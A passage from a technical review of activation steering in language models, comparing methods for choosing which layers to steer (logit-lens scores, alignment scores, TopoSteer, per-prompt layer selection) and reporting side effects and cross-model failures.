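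The score was more useful for predicting *which* concepts a vector can steer. Billa built 25 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, and could test steering on 24 of them. The families had similar wording and about 22 items per answer, so that differences in format would not hide differences between concepts. In five Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, the correlation between a concept's highest score at any layer and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. In Gemma, the logit lens reached 41% accuracy on continents, and steering had an effect of up to 20 points. The lens never got "ancient" or "modern" right, and steering had no effect on them.

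Concepts like the latter inflate the correlation. Among concepts with a score above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma, but at least 0.84 in the other three models. Odd and even numbers are an exception. Their score in Gemma reached 0.27, but steering added less than one point because the vector ranked more than 13,000 other tokens above the target.

Billa then compared the predicted layer with the middle one in longer completions. He wrote 20 prompts with the answer "Paris" and 20 with the answer "London", and steered the London prompts towards Paris. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the middle layer, 13, left the text unchanged. Steering at layer 22, which had the highest score, made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering at layer 8 also changed nothing, while steering at layer 13 made the model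 put the British government in Paris. The successful layer is at 88% depth in both models.

To explain why the score works, Billa treats the rest of the model as just the unembedding. The vector $v$ then changes the token scores by about $W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(v)$, so steering works if this expression favours "Paris". This is a reasonable approximation near the last layer, but Gemma has another 12 layers after layer 13. Shafran and Geva's formula accounts for these later layers through the matrix $J$. Billa's score is suited to finding layers where a vector acts directly on the next word, and may miss layers where it works by changing later computation. For example, replacing "spider" with "ant" has to happen early enough for the model to count the ant's legs.

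It is less clear why the middle layers failed. Billa suggests that they contain the answer in a form that a simple vector cannot use, because a small trained network could often recover it there. But the small network may have computed some answers itself. For sequences, it was right more than half the time by layer 1, perhaps because it had learned that Thursday follows Wednesday. For word changes and analogies, it passed 50% only at layers 19 and 20, so layer 13 may not have contained the answer. The vectors at the two layers may also have differed in relative strength.

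### Two predictors with nearly opposite preferences

Two other methods choose layers by looking at the individual differences $\delta_{\ell,i}$ that make up a steering vector. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measure how well they agree. With $\hat\delta_{\ell,i}$ for a difference scaled to length 1, their alignment score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of differences:

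$$\mathcal{A}(\ell) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\hat\delta_{\ell,i}\cdot\hat\delta_{\ell,j}$$

They tested 20 concepts, including humour, sycophancy and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, they combined five pairs of instructions with 100 questions, which gave 500 differences per layer. They computed alignment from the hidden states just before the model began its answer, but steered with a vector averaged over the tokens of the answers because it worked better. A language model judged how strongly each steered answer expressed the concept.

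Layers with high alignment were more likely to work well at a suitable strength, and the best depth differed a lot between concepts. When Robertson and colleagues searched only the 15 best-aligned layers, they needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to get within 5% of the best result. Fifteen layers are more than half of the layers in Gemma-2-2B, but the restriction also saved 43% of the trials in Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. The quality of the best result hardly changed on average, but it dropped noticeably for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points on a 100-point scale.

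Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, instead favour layers where the differences are spread out. They first put all dimensions of the hidden states on a common scale. They then treat each difference as a point in space, connect all the points with the shortest possible network of straight lines, and use its total length as the score:

$$s(\ell) = \min_{T}\sum_{(i,j)\in T}\lVert\delta_{\ell,i} - \delta_{\ell,j}\rVert$$

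where $T$ runs over all trees that connect the points. In one version, they also scale every difference to length 1 so that only its direction counts. Two differences with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are then 0.45 apart, while two at right angles are 1.41 apart. This version prefers layers where the differences disagree, which Robertson and colleagues' score would tend to rank low.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method with yes-or-no questions about six traits, such as conscientiousness, and measured the probability of the answer that fits the trait. The table gives the averages, in percent, for steering at one layer. They chose the random layer from the middle third of the model. LayerNavigator is an earlier method that looks for layers where the contrasting texts are well separated and the differences between them point in similar directions.

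| Model | No steering | Random middle layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

No method beat a random middle layer by more than 3.4 points, except in Qwen-3B. There, the length-1 version chose the last of the 36 layers for all six traits, while LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 25, counting from 0. The gap grew when Nguyen and colleagues steered at three layers. For conscientiousness, steering at layers 33 to 35 gave 84.9% and steering at layers 21 to 23 gave 51.6%, compared with roughly 70% without steering.

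The 7.5-point gain from steering at the last layer could come from correcting a general lean towards "Yes" or "No", or from making the model more or less confident. It probably doesn't come from a change of attitude. A vector added after the last layer affects only the choice of the next word, and it shifts the balance between "Yes" and "No" in much the same way for every question, but "Yes" fits the trait in only half of the questions and "No" fits it in the other half.

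The two predictors don't necessarily contradict each other. Robertson and colleagues judged whole answers to open questions, while Nguyen and colleagues scored a single word, which steering at a late layer can be enough to change. Testing both predictors on the same concepts, with both ways of scoring, would show whether this explains the difference.

### Choosing layers for each prompt

Even the best fixed layer may be wrong for some prompts. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) tested this with the same kind of yes-or-no questions on Llama-3-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B, which both have 32 layers. For every question, they measured the effect of steering at each layer alone and at all 4,960 combinations of three layers. Effective layers clustered in a middle band, but the best combination depended on the question. In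 all twelve settings they checked, a question's own best layers worked better than layers taken from another question with the same correct answer.

Finding those layers requires knowing which answer fits the trait, so for practical use Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a small network to rank the layers from the prompt's text. Steering at its top three layers achieved 93% of the best possible gain on Llama and 66% on Aya, excluding questions where the model already gave the right answer a probability of at least 99%. This also beat the best fixed set of three layers by an average of 3.6 points on Llama and 0.4 on Aya.

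A simpler method did about as well as choosing layers for each question. It uses a classifier to predict whether "Yes" or "No" fits the trait, then steers at a fixed set of layers for that answer. Choosing layers for each question beat it in only 4 of 12 settings on Llama and none of 12 on Aya. Most of the gain therefore comes from predicting which answer fits the trait and using layers that push towards it. This works on a benchmark with two possible answers, but most requests to a chatbot have no such answer to predict.

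The failures of steering at a single fixed set of layers also suggest that the vectors partly push the model towards a particular word. On Llama, the sets that lowered the probability of the right answer on questions whose answer was "No" raised it by 10 to 19 points on questions whose answer was "Yes". When Nelwan and Wicaksono steered at the five layers with the best average effects, they turned 249 correct answers wrong and only 228 wrong answers right.

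Adding more layers also makes the push stronger. On Llama, vectors from neighbouring effective layers had an average cosine similarity of 0.65. If three such vectors have equal length and the layers in between pass them on unchanged, their sum is

$$\sqrt{3 + 6 \times 0.65} \approx 2.6$$

times as long as one of them. With four layers at full strength, a fixed set lowered the average probability of the right answer on Llama by 4.0 points. At half strength, the same method raised it by 10.1 points. A comparison between one layer and several can thus be a comparison between a weak push and a strong one.

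### Forcing a word or changing a text

An answer of "Yes" is weak evidence that a model has taken on a trait. Nelwan and Wicaksono found cases where the model gave the answer that fits the trait and then explained that it held no such belief. They also had another language model rate how far the explanations endorsed the trait. With steering, the average rating rose from 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama and from 0.34 to 0.45 on Aya, so steering affected the explanations too.

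A vector's effects are easier to see in longer texts. At layer 30 of Gemma-4-31B, shortly after the early block found with the Jacobian lens, two directions with an especially strong influence on the output change the kind of document the model seems to be writing. Steering along one of them made the model describe an English village with a manor, a noble family and a very ancient past. Steering the opposite way made it describe the village's new homes, businesses and growing economy. The other direction made a tenancy agreement sound as if a child had written it, and its opposite made friends discussing a night out talk like academics.

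These changes fit the idea that vectors added after the early layers can alter a text's setting and imagined author, since none of them consists of inserting one particular word. But they are selected examples from a single layer, and showing that the boundary between early and later layers matters would require the same test in the early layers.

Steering can also change a text without involving the middle layers. A vector in the last layer can raise the scores of words like "ship" at every token, which could partly produce several of the concepts that Robertson and colleagues tested, such as constant nautical references. Humour or hedging probably depends more on how the model plans a sentence. The Paris example is somewhere in between. Once a vector added in a late layer has made the model write "Paris", the model can attend to that word at later tokens, so it can mention the 16th arrondissement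 without any change in how earlier layers represent Big Ben.

### Side effects

A vector can produce the target behaviour and still make the text less coherent. Robertson and colleagues therefore asked the judge to rate coherence separately and optimised the average of the two ratings. This average can hide a failure, so the two ratings are more informative separately. For example, a fluent answer that shows no trace of the concept scores $(0 + 100)/2 = 50$.

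Billa measured side effects by how much the steering vector changed the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. Across 27 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, this change had a correlation of 0.96 with the vector's length. For arithmetic, the gain in the target answer per unit of unwanted change was 0.84 at layer 23, compared with 0.09 at layer 13. In some cases the middle layer did less damage, but only because the vector had no effect there.

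Nguyen and colleagues found that steering can reduce fluency with little effect on exam scores. When they steered Qwen-32B towards building alliances at three layers chosen one after another, its score for the fitting answer rose from 92.0% to 94.3%, but perplexity rose from 3.8 to 16.1. In a test of steering for conscientiousness, the same model's MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Multiple-choice scores seem to measure fluency as poorly here as they did for deleted layers.

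The damage can also be uneven across traits. Nelwan and Wicaksono counted 942 cases where steering raised perplexity by more than 100, and 915 of them came from a single trait, the desire to create allies, in Llama at full strength. In that setting, steering three layers produced 30 such cases, and steering five produced 624. A test on one or two other traits would have missed nearly all of these cases.

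### Failures across models

These experiments each cover a handful of models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It covered DoLa and two methods that try to compress a task into a vector. For example, a vector made from a prompt that lists several countries with their capitals should make the model name the capital of a new country without seeing the list. The paper did not test contrastive activation addition.

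A *task vector* is the hidden state at one layer after such a prompt, and it replaces the state in the new prompt. A *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the experimenter adds it to the state instead. Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer and compared the resulting accuracy with the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. Their 11 tasks covered capitals, antonyms, past tenses and translation. The table gives the share of model-task combinations that recovered at least a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

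| Method | Half | Three-quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures use the best layer for each combination. That layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Task vectors were usually much less effective on average across layers than at their best layer, so using the same layer throughout would have given worse results. Function vectors also needed different strengths in different models. In Mistral-7B v0.3, function vectors had no effect on the capitals task until Da Silva and colleagues included 128 attention heads, and they kept improving up to 512, about half of the model's heads.

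Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Further training after pretraining tended to improve function vectors but weaken task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues also compared the models' layer counts, head counts, vocabulary sizes, attention types and context lengths, but found no pattern that explained which models respond to steering.
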